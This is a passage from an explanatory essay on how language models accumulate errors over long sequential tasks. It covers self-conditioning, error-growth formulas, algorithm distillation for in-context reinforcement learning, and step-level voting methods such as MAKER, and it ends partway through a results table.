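Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the answer right, may weaken its habit of continuing a text in the same manner. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may have been able to think about each turn afresh because its working from earlier turns was deleted before each new one.

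The other experiments do not settle which explanation is right. Gemma3 models without the special training still showed self-conditioning when asked to reason step by step. But their reasoning had to stay in the history, because they stopped reasoning when it was deleted. The comparison therefore changed both the training and what remained in the context, so it cannot isolate the effect of training.

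Another experiment gave a Gemma3 model only its most recent turns. The model's runs lasted longer, which shows that removing old material can help without special training. However, this removed old answers as well as old working, and also shortened the input. Dropping earlier turns was possible only because the latest total contains everything needed to continue. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models gained little and sometimes made mistakes in the check.

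A third possibility is specific to this task. Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' working and found that it did not refer back to earlier totals. All the words were still in the context, so a model could ignore its old totals and recompute from the words. This would protect it from planted errors, but would not work in a task where the model's own answers are the only record of the state.

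Reasoning may not be a general cure. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, and accuracy dropped by 10 to 20%. The new answers tended to contain errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. Neither external feedback nor a successful check by the model itself eliminated the effect. The result does not contradict the Qwen3 finding, because the context contained failed attempts at a problem rather than earlier steps in a procedure. But it suggests that a model can still be misled when it has a reason to use the faulty material.

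A direct test would plant errors in the earlier working of one reasoning-trained model and vary only whether that working stays in the context. If the model did equally well either way, training would be the better explanation.

### Frontier scores and newer measurements

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Most of the difference came from letting models write out their working before answering. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without doing so, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, handled more than 100. Using a similar number of tokens for many short answers and taking a majority vote helped much less.

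Those scores are for models from 2025. They also don't measure strictly sequential work, since a model that receives all the words at once can add them in groups. A version with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to split up this way, gave similar results. The models could not multiply even two matrices without writing out their working, but could multiply many more when they did.

Measurements on models from late 2026 come from more complicated tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides tasks in a computer terminal into six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74% and completed all six in 16%. A difference of 14 percentage points per segment therefore becomes a nearly threefold difference over the whole task. The per-segment average is a geometric mean, so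 raising it to the sixth power gives the share of complete runs whether or not the segments are equally difficult. The agreement with the p^H formula is therefore not evidence for a constant error rate.

In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event has to cause the next. On 13-stage chains, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short ones, as did Claude Fable 5.1 working through the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's Codex tool. Long chains are still difficult, but the software around a model can change how steeply its performance falls. Neither benchmark tests execution alone, because the models also have to work out what to do.

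### How the error rate changes with length

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed Turing Programs) measured how accuracy falls as length increases on simpler tasks. The tasks were replacing each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics using a fixed table. The researchers tested five models without tools, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually on 100 problems at each length.

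If every step had the same independent chance of error, the logarithm of the success rate would fall in a straight line as the length N increased. It fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task that they measured. They describe the decline with

P(whole answer correct) = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where β₀ is roughly the error rate on a very short problem and α is the accumulation factor. With α = 1, this is the constant-error-rate formula. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. With α = 1.01, the effective error rate per step doubles for every 70 steps added to the problem. The length at which half the answers were wrong ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

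Raju and Netrapalli arrive at another curve by modeling a possible cause. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest. They assume that it gives the irrelevant tokens slightly too much weight, that these small errors add up in proportion to the length c, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. When the error can point in two directions, their formula simplifies to

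P(whole answer correct) = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise per token. The table compares the three curves after setting each to 50% at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulation factor α = 1.01 | Attention noise, two directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 84% | 92% | Above 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 81% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 2% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | Practically 0% | 4% |

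Both newer curves stay high for longer and then drop more steeply, so tests on short problems can overstate how reliable a model is on long ones.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks and three reasoning models with about 200,000 prompts, and it usually fitted well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted when the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. This suggests that the model had been using different methods at different lengths. Another experiment supports their account of the cause. They had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash write each number as a polynomial before multiplying, so that every digit carried a label for its place. Flash then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

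Hou and colleagues tried four curves that allow a sharp drop, and all four described their data about equally well, so a good fit alone is weak evidence about the cause. The data do rule out a constant, independent error rate on these tasks. They also rule out a shortage of context, since the failures came at lengths far below the models' limits. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot be the cause either, because a mixture of easy and hard problems would make long runs succeed more often than the formula predicts, and here they succeeded less often.

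In the letter task, each letter can be replaced without knowing the previous answer, though the model still has to keep track of its position in the string. Accuracy can therefore fall faster than the formula predicts even when no wrong total is passed along. But α describes how the error rate changes between short and long problems, not between early and late steps of one run. A model that switches to a less careful method on long strings would produce the same curve.

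Splitting the problem helped. On the quantum-mechanics task, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its 50% point at about 80 steps when it answered in one piece, at 136 when it solved two halves separately, and at 155 with three parts. If the error rate were constant, splitting would not be expected to help.

### Separating the parts of a step

A single accuracy figure for each step can hide which part is failing. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scores the parts separately. At each of 400 steps, Qwen3-8B, run without reasoning, receives a record containing a short code, two integers and a random token. It must reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the token. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stay in its context.

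Over 20 runs, the three parts behaved very differently:

| Part of the step | What happened over 400 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Adding one to the count | No errors in 8,000 steps |
| Processing the current record | About 0.4 to 0.5% errors per step throughout, with no clear rise |
| Recognizing duplicates | Errors rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step after step 200 |

Although duplicate errors rose over the run, the model recognized codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as well late in the run as early on. The additional errors came from repeats of codes seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late, and from new codes wrongly reported as duplicates, which became more common as the list of old codes grew. So an error rate can rise because later steps require more memory, even if the model doesn't get worse at the same task. Serval's results are evidence against a decline that affects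 every operation equally, although the data are consistent with up to about a twofold rise in errors on the current record.

The count had been perfect, but it went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. Errors on the current record hardly changed. Total prompt length cannot explain the wrong counts, because at step 100 the prompt was only about 14% longer than in the ordinary runs, and in those runs the count had stayed correct with much longer prompts.

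Serval tested where the count came from by changing one of the model's answers around step 100 to make it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high when checked 16 to 20 steps later. The model was evidently continuing from its last written number rather than recounting the records. It also kept adding one correctly, so the state was damaged but the update still worked, as with the running sum that stays one too low after a single slip. One planted error was not enough to cause self-conditioning here, whereas Sinha and colleagues filled the history with errors and used a harder update.

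Stating the correct count before every message repaired the planted error within one or two steps. It also prevented errors when irrelevant text was inserted. With that text alone, 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps had a wrong count at some point, but none did when each message also came with the correct count. Neutral text of the same length did not prevent these errors. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four kept the right count to the end and five never recovered it. The test program, which always had the correct count, supplied the reminders.

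## Imitating an algorithm that learns

The teacher algorithms so far have small states, such as a running total, a set of reached nodes or a tape. A reinforcement-learning algorithm also repeats one rule. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts a network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. But its state is the network's weights, which may number in the millions, and its behavior late in a run can be very different from its behavior at the start. A second network that could imitate this process would get better at new tasks without changing its own weights.

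Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to build such a network at DeepMind.

### How algorithm distillation works

1. Train a separate reinforcement-learning agent on each of many tasks. Save every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy episodes to the last. (An episode is one attempt at the task.)
2. Train a transformer to predict the agent's next action from a stretch of this history that covers several episodes.
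3. Freeze the transformer and give it a new task. Its own observations, actions and rewards now fill its context, and the oldest ones drop out as new ones arrive.

This is behavior cloning with the usual log loss, except that the teacher is a learning algorithm instead of a finished expert. Because the teacher improves during each recording, the transformer has to predict slightly better play than its context contains to predict the teacher's actions well. In a rollout, each episode should then be a little better than the ones before it.

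The simplest test was a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among ten "arms" with different average rewards. The teacher was UCB, a classic method that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward so far and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the other tests, the learner could find a hidden goal only through rewards.

| Environment | What is hidden | Episode length |
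| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark Room | One goal cell in a 9 × 9 grid | 20 steps |
| Dark Key-to-Door | A key and a door in a 9 × 9 grid | 50 steps |
| Watermaze | A platform in a 3D pool, which the learner sees as images | 50 steps |

The teachers were two standard algorithms for training neural networks, A3C and DQN. Laskin and colleagues recorded 2,000 learning histories for each grid environment and 4,000 for Watermaze.

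The frozen transformer improved with experience in every environment. In Dark Key-to-Door, which has 6,561 combinations of key and door, it became nearly optimal after training on fewer than 2,000 of them. A transformer trained only on recordings of finished experts mostly failed to improve. When the researchers filled the context with episodes from a half-trained agent, the expert-trained transformer kept playing at about that agent's level, while the distilled transformer improved until it was close to optimal.

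The transformer needed two to four episodes of context to learn a nearly optimal method, though it showed the first signs of improvement with about one. It also needed many training tasks. In Dark Key-to-Door, networks trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not improve on new ones, and the best networks were trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks.

The transformer learned in fewer episodes than its teachers, though the teachers reached a slightly higher final level. Part of the speed came from how the researchers prepared the recordings. A3C ran 100 copies of the agent at once, all updating the same weights, but each recording followed a single copy. Each recording therefore showed one agent improving at a rate that had required the experience of 100. In another experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of a history, so each episode in the training data reflected ten episodes of progress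 since the one before it.

There was little sign of compounding error. In the grid environments, performance did not collapse over rollouts of 1,000 episodes, hundreds of times longer than the context. One likely reason is that a learning history, unlike an expert's recordings, contains many mistakes and shows what the agent did after them.

### Learning to learn, or recognizing the task

Critics soon objected that the tasks were too simple, and too similar to one another, to show that the network had learned a learning algorithm. In Dark Room, the goal stays in the same cell from one episode to the next, so once the context contains a reward, it also contains the goal's coordinates. The network could succeed by returning to where it last received a reward, and wandering around if it hasn't received one. No cell is more than eight moves from the start, and a systematic search would find any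 goal in fewer than ten episodes, so there is little else to learn.

The same rule explains why the expert-trained network fails. Its training recordings contain almost nothing but success, so they rarely show what to do when the reward doesn't arrive. Laskin and colleagues give a similar explanation, which is that the network has to explore but learned from experts that don't.

The bandit result is more convincing because the test changed where the rewards were. They were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test, yet the distilled network did nearly as well as UCB itself. A network that had only memorized where rewards tend to be would have kept pulling odd-numbered arms. However, UCB's entire state is just 20 numbers, a count and an average for each of the ten arms, and they can be recomputed from the list of past pulls.

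Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfectly trained network would do:

P(action | context) = Σ P(task | context) × P(action | context, task)

where the sum is over all the tasks in the training distribution. They interpret this as two stages: the network infers which task it faces, then acts as the teacher would on that task.

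How much the network relies on the first stage depends on the length of the context. If the context holds the teacher's complete history, the last factor in the formula is the same for every task, because the teacher has no other information about the task. The network then has to imitate the learning rule itself. If the context holds only the last four episodes out of thousands, the teacher's next action also depends on what it learned earlier. The network can't see those earlier episodes, but it can infer what the teacher learned from them if it recognizes the task. Short contexts therefore encourage the network to rely on recognizing the task, as the critics suspected.

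In these environments, the training histories don't have to come from a real learning algorithm. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) used artificial histories, made by adding noise to the actions of existing policies. Networks trained on this data also learned to reach unseen goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door. Since no learning algorithm had produced the histories, the networks cannot have copied one from them. They may have learned something more general, such as how to improve on the behavior shown in their context.

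What a network learns also depends on whether the tasks in the recorded histories change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that histories of unchanging tasks may teach a model to keep relying on whatever earned high rewards in the past. Histories in which rewards change could teach it to adapt.

### Longer histories

*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) describes training segments that span several episodes as crucial for the method. Training a transformer on such long segments takes a lot of compute, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the context length. Two later studies replaced or supplemented attention with a recurrent memory of fixed size.

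*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) uses Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose compute grows linearly with sequence length, and tests it on simulated robots with real-valued actions. In the table, "full history" means a teacher's whole run with only every fourth, eighth or tenth episode kept.

| Task | What is hidden | Training tasks | Effect of context length |
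| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach with a two-joint arm | Position of the target | 70 | Shorter contexts learned more efficiently |
| Push a cylinder with an arm | Positions of cylinder and target | 35 | Short contexts did very well, full history slightly better |
| Run like a cheetah | Required speed | 15 | Only full history learned effectively |
| Run on four legs | Required direction | 30 | The longest contexts did best |

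Mamba beat a transformer of similar size on all four tasks, by a small margin on the reaching-arm and cheetah tasks and a larger one on the other two. These results extend the method to harder control problems, but they don't settle the critics' question, because the hidden part of each task is still only a speed, a direction, or one or two positions. A network that learned in training to run at any speed only has to identify which speed earns the reward.

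Ma and colleagues kept a transformer but gave it a compressed memory. Whenever the recent history fills its window, a second transformer condenses the old memory and the recent steps into a few vectors. A learned gate then controls how much of the old memory is overwritten.

One test used a bandit task with an interruption. The teacher, UCB, made 50 pulls, followed by a run of random actions with no reward, and then UCB made 50 more pulls on the same arms. The interruption always lasted 50 steps in training. A transformer with a short window lost the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. One with a long window coped with interruptions of 50 steps but did much worse at 100 and 200. It may also have lost the early pulls, or it may have failed because it had never trained on such long sequences. The network with compressed memory matched UCB at all three lengths.

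Compression also complicates training, because gradients have to pass back through many rounds of it. Ma and colleagues name unstable training as their method's main limitation.

### A guarantee, and what it assumes

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove how closely a network trained this way will match its teacher. Let T be the total number of steps in a learning history, counted across all its episodes, and let each step pay at most one point. With n recorded histories, the gap in expected total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

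c T² √R × (√(log(N T/δ) / n) + √ε)

where c is a constant. N is the effective number of candidate networks, and ε measures how far the best of them is from the teacher.

The factor R arises because the theorem allows one algorithm to generate the histories while another supplies the actions to imitate. It measures how different the histories would have been if the second algorithm had generated them. R is an average over products of T probability ratios, so it can be very large. If the second algorithm gives each chosen action twice the probability that the first one does, 20 steps make R about a million. In algorithm distillation, the same algorithm does both, so R is 1.

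Even when R = 1, training and rollout differ, because the learner will still produce histories that differ from the recorded ones. The bound accounts for this through T², by the same reasoning as Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, but it may be too large by a factor of T. If the entire history counts as the state, Foster and colleagues' later bound for teachers that act at random grows with T rather than T².

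More recordings shrink the term with n, but they don't reduce ε, the penalty for misspecification. The guarantee is useful only if some setting of the transformer's weights can imitate the learning algorithm. Lin and colleagues therefore construct such settings for several algorithms, and the transformer depth required varies a lot between them.

For LinUCB, a version of UCB that estimates rewards by linear regression, the number of layers grows roughly as √T. The size of the network then feeds back into the bound through N. In their construction, log N can grow like T^3.5, so the bound on the average loss per step grows like T^2.75/√n. Doubling the length of the run would take about 45 times as many recordings to keep that bound where it was. (These are upper limits, and real networks may need far less.)

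For UCB-VI, which learns to act in a world with finitely many states, the construction uses 2H + 8 layers, where H is the length of one episode. The number of episodes affects the width. It does not affect the depth, because UCB-VI learns by counting how often each action led to each outcome, and attention can add up a whole history in one layer. The remaining layers are used to plan backward through a single episode.

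Lin and colleagues note another limit of the guarantee, which is that if the recorded algorithm performs poorly, no number of recordings will make the network perform well. In a related method that avoids this problem, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer to predict the best action for each task, whatever the recorded agent did. They prove that the transformer can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its data, but the method requires knowing the best actions during training.

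### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Most modern learning algorithms use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a network's weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how a frozen transformer can imitate a few such steps while it processes its input.

Take the simplest case, a prediction y = wx with one weight w. The context contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, so the right weight is 2. Start from w = 0 and repeat the update

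w ← w + 0.1 × Σ (y − wx)x

The first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, and the next two give 1.5 and 1.75. For a new input of 3, the prediction after one step is

0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 3

This is an attention operation. The layer multiplies the new input with each earlier input to compare them, then uses the results to weight the earlier answers. The output is what a model trained for one step would give, although the transformer's own weights haven't changed. Each further layer can carry out another step. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* also presents strong evidence that transformers trained on simple regression problems learn this construction, and that deeper ones use an accelerated version of it.

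Researchers disagree about which method trained transformers use. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) finds that they use a variant of gradient descent that rescales the steps to suit the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method instead of gradient descent. The method affects how much learning fits into a given number of layers. In the example above, each step halves the error, so reducing it from 0.5 to about 0.00002 takes about 15 steps. A second-order method typically squares a small error at each step, as Newton's method does, and would take four.

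The same idea extends to reinforcement learning. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that a block of simplified attention can carry out the updates of two standard methods, SARSA and actor-critic. All these results concern either linear models or a small number of updates, whereas training a deep network to play a video game takes millions of updates.

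### The serial-depth argument

A skeptical argument from March 2026 starts from that difference. It imagines a transformer that watches a deep Q-network (the kind of agent that DQN trains) learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch. The transformer is then frozen and left to play. Would it keep improving for another ten million moves, until it played far better than anything it had seen? The argument concludes that it would not:

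1. What the agent does after a million updates depends on all of them in order, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left.
2. The imitator's weights are frozen, so it has to reproduce the effect of those updates in its activations.
3. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information cannot travel from a later layer back to an earlier one. This limits how many steps of computation can build on one another.
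4. Written reasoning sends results back to the first layer as text, but the network must make sense of that text anew in every pass.

The argument is compatible with imitation working in principle. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, including the deep Q-network and its training code, and would eventually settle on the right one. A transformer can only settle on the closest approximation it can compute. The argument is also compatible with a frozen network imitating a little learning, such as a few steps of gradient descent.

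#### Must the updates happen in order?

A network can imitate some learning algorithms without needing more layers as the horizon grows. UCB chooses its actions one at a time, but its state is a set of counts and averages that a network can compute from the history all at once. In Lin and colleagues' construction for UCB-VI, the depth does not depend on the number of episodes. LinUCB does need more layers for longer horizons, but only about √T for T steps, or on the order of 1,000 for a million steps if we ignore constants.

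A deep Q-network has no obvious shortcut of this kind. Its updates also determine which actions it takes, and therefore which data it learns from next. The premise therefore holds best for the learners that people most want to imitate, and poorly for those on which distillation has worked most convincingly.

An imitator might not need to reproduce the teacher's exact weights. A different, faster learning method would be enough if it reached similar behavior. Similarly, a transformer may solve regression with a second-order method even though its training examples don't show how to solve it.

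#### Could a recurrent state hold what the teacher learned?

A recurrent network is not limited to a fixed depth, because its state at one step feeds into the next. With a large enough state, it could in principle store another network's weights and apply one update to them at every step. A skeptic would reply that training would never find such a solution in practice, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the original algorithm.

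The number of updates is less of an obstacle to training than it seems, because a learning algorithm applies the same rule at every step. A network could perhaps learn that rule from short histories and then keep applying it, as looped networks do with mazes. The risk is that a faulty rule can fit every short run, as it did in the breadth-first search networks that flooded.

The two recurrent designs above test this only weakly. Within one layer, Mamba's new state is a linear function of its old one, so the state amounts to a weighted sum of past inputs rather than the result of a long series of corrections, each made to the one before. The compressed memory of Ma and colleagues is closer to the case the reply depends on, since each round of compression runs the old memory through a whole transformer. But it has only been used to store information such as which arm of a bandit gives the highest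 reward.

#### Is imitation to blame, or the transformer?

The depth limit does not depend on how a network was trained. If a transformer has too few layers to carry out a million dependent updates, neither reinforcement learning nor setting every weight by hand can give it that ability. On this view, the argument should target the fixed-depth architecture. A recurrent network trained by imitation might be able to do a task that no training method could enable a transformer to do.

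In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning on the game Frozen Lake, in which a player must cross a grid without falling into hidden holes. Their data came from learning agents, but they shuffled the episodes, so there was no steady improvement to imitate. On new maps, the model's average score still rose about tenfold within 30 episodes, even though its weights were fixed.

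So a network can learn to improve from its context without imitating ordered histories. This does not show that reinforcement learning overcomes the depth limit, because the maps were only three to five tiles wide and an agent could learn most of what there was to know about them in a few dozen episodes. The model also explored poorly by itself, whereas an imitator can copy exploration from its teacher. Rentschler and Roberts had to replace many of the model's early actions with random ones, gradually handing over control during the first 20 episodes.

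#### Does writing things down help?

Generating text formally removes the limit that a fixed number of layers places on sequential computation. A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes through its layers, and each pass can build on the text from earlier ones. Kraus and colleagues' result on Turing machines implies that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation this way, including training another network. The skeptic accepts this but considers it irrelevant in practice, because for a network with a million weights, writing out every new weight after each of a million updates would take a trillion numbers.

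People take notes when they learn rather than writing down the state of their synapses, and a model could do the same. The skeptic answers with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained only on texts from before linear algebra existed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the model has to build that understanding from the raw text within a single pass. If it writes a note, the next pass has to understand the note in the same way. A human student, by contrast, would find the notes easier to read each week because the student's brain had changed.

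Defenders of written reasoning reply that some text is much easier for a model to use. Once a model has worked out what a matrix does, it can write an explanation that its early layers can easily use, and reinforcement learning could reward it for writing notes that help it later. The skeptic responds that a good textbook already contains such explanations.

The disagreement is about how far learning can be compressed. A running total fits into one number that the next step can use immediately, but a million weights do not fit into a page of notes. It is unclear where most useful knowledge falls between these two, and the textbook example is only a prediction. The argument applies only to frozen networks. A system that periodically trained on its own successful work would change its weights and could keep what it learned that way.

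### Capacity or compounding error

Even if the serial-depth argument is right, it predicts a different failure from compounding error. Both would make an imitator fall further behind its teacher as a run went on, but they have different causes and remedies.

To test whether an imitator falls behind because its errors compound, we could let the teacher learn for 10,000 episodes, put the teacher's history in the imitator's context, and ask for the next action. If the imitator answers correctly but falls behind when it runs on its own history, its errors are compounding. If it answers wrongly even with the teacher's history, its own earlier mistakes can't be the cause. The network may be too shallow to compute what the teacher has learned, it may have learned the wrong rule, or its context window may be too short to include the episodes that matter. Trying a longer window and a deeper network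 would help to separate these explanations.

DAgger could reduce compounding error here because UCB, for example, can compute the next arm to pull from any history of pulls and rewards that the imitator produced. But DAgger could not make up for a network having too few layers. In Lin and colleagues' bound, this lack of capacity appears as ε, which stays the same even if the teacher provides more histories.

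### Cutting the histories short

A direct way to test whether a network has learned to learn is to train it on only the early part of each learning history and then run it for longer. Suppose a teacher's average score rises from 0 to 90 over 1,000 episodes and stands at 40 after 300. An imitator is trained on only the first 300 episodes of each history, then run for 1,000. Its score should level off near 40 if it has only learned what agents do at each stage, but continue toward 90, as the teacher's did, if it has learned the update rule.

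The training data alone don't determine which of these outcomes will occur, because a rule that improves for 300 episodes and then stops improving fits the shortened histories exactly as well as one that keeps improving. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help either, since it covers only rollouts as long as the recordings. Longer rollouts therefore test length generalization, with a learning algorithm as the teacher.

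The test needs a task where the teacher's later progress depends on strategies absent from all the shortened histories, including those from other tasks. Dark Room would be useless because even a poor agent sometimes stumbles on the goal, and a network that simply returns to the last reward would beat its teacher without having learned to learn. Learning faster than the teacher would not count as a pass, because thinning the recordings is enough to produce it.

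None of the distillation studies above ran this test, but several compared the learner with the source of its data.

| Study | Source of the training data | Learner's final level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laskin and colleagues | Agents trained until they converged | Slightly below the agents |
| Beaussant and Mounsif | Agents trained for 100,000 to 500,000 steps per task | Close to the agents on the simplest task, below them on the other three |
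| Ma and colleagues, Dark Key-to-Door | Agents that remained far from optimal | Held back by the quality of the agents |
| *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* | Suboptimal policies with added noise | Above the policies |

The Dark Key-to-Door result is the closest to a negative answer, because the agents left plenty of room for improvement. But the agents themselves may have stopped improving, in which case a perfect imitator would have stopped too.

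The noise experiment is the only one in which the learner ended up better than its source. It shows that a network can continue a trend somewhat beyond the best behavior in its data. Because the trend came from noise, there was no learning algorithm whose next steps could be compared with the network's. The rooms also had only a single hidden goal or a key and a door, so doing a little better than a mediocre policy may require only walking straight to where the reward was.

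## Catching errors while the procedure runs

A learner that makes mistakes can still be reliable over a long run if something repairs them along the way. The simplest model of this has two states, correct and in error. At each step, a correct run goes wrong with probability e, and a run in error returns to correct with probability r. In the long run, the flow into each state must equal the flow out of it. If x is the share of time in error, then

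(1 − x)e = xr

and so x = e/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is about 5%, however long the run goes on. Without repair, the constant-error-rate formula puts 63% of runs in error after 100 steps and 99% after 500.

In the model, an error does no lasting damage. Wang and colleagues' version, described in the first section, adds a chance of permanent failure for as long as the error lasts. If a task requires every step to be right, repairing an error afterwards doesn't help, so the system has to catch it before committing to the step.

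Repair also depends on detecting the error. If a system has only a 5% chance per step of detecting an error and fixes 80% of the errors it detects, r is 0.04 and the share of time it spends in error rises to 20%.

### Voting on every step

MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab, catches errors before committing to a step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. The underlying model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. MAKER works as follows:

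1. Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

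No call includes the earlier replies, so self-conditioning cannot occur. When Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate per move stayed about the same.

To find the accuracy of the vote, suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, whose probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). Each sequence that the right answer wins is therefore p^k / (1 − p)^k times as likely as its mirror image. One side always wins in the end, so

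P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead divides the odds of a wrong decision by 99.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Chance of a perfect 20-disk run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The average number of votes per move is about k/(2p − 1), so going from k = 3 to k = 4 adds roughly one call per move. A lead of five (k = 5) would give the same 99% for a run about 100 times as long. GPT-4.1 mini made on the order of one error per 1,000 replies of normal length, and at that rate k = 3 was enough.

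Voting on single moves keeps the compute low. If each call made 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each move, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and two calls would hardly ever agree.

MAKER needs someone to break the task into small steps, each with an answer that the system can compare exactly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy. Voting can't catch a flaw in the strategy, because every call follows the same one. The researchers also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version that breaks up the task on its own.

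The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one. If the right answer has probability p = 0.4 and the wrong replies all agree, it wins the vote 23% of the time at k = 3 and 8% at k = 6, so increasing k makes the result worse.

Finally, the formula assumes that replies err independently, which was only partly true of MAKER. Two trial runs over the same 10,000 random moves had no errors in common. But in the full run, if errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when Meyerson and colleagues counted overlong replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds to decide.

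### Steps that defeat a vote

Shared errors are a bigger problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) uses to test this kind of decomposition. A row of 2n + 1 cells holds n red and n blue checkers, which must change sides by sliding and jumping. With n = 13 this takes 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On the hardest moves, it usually left out a checker when copying a long row of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. In the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk has its own number, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks.

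Once a checker goes missing, later calls can't detect the error because their input includes only the current board. Splitting a task into single steps keeps old mistakes out of the context, but it also removes the evidence that could reveal a new one.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, keeps a little of that context:

1. The model gives several independent answers for the next move. If they all agree, the system accepts the move.
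2. If they disagree, the model plays eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it.
3. The system discards any of these sequences that contradict a move it has already accepted.
4. Each remaining sequence casts one vote on the disputed move, until one answer is three votes ahead.

Starting the call earlier helps because a move that is hard for a model at the start of a call can be easy later in it. With n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when the call began with that move, 74% when it began one move earlier, and every time it began two moves earlier.

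The table shows o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs of each puzzle.

| Method | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 | Tokens per run, n = 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
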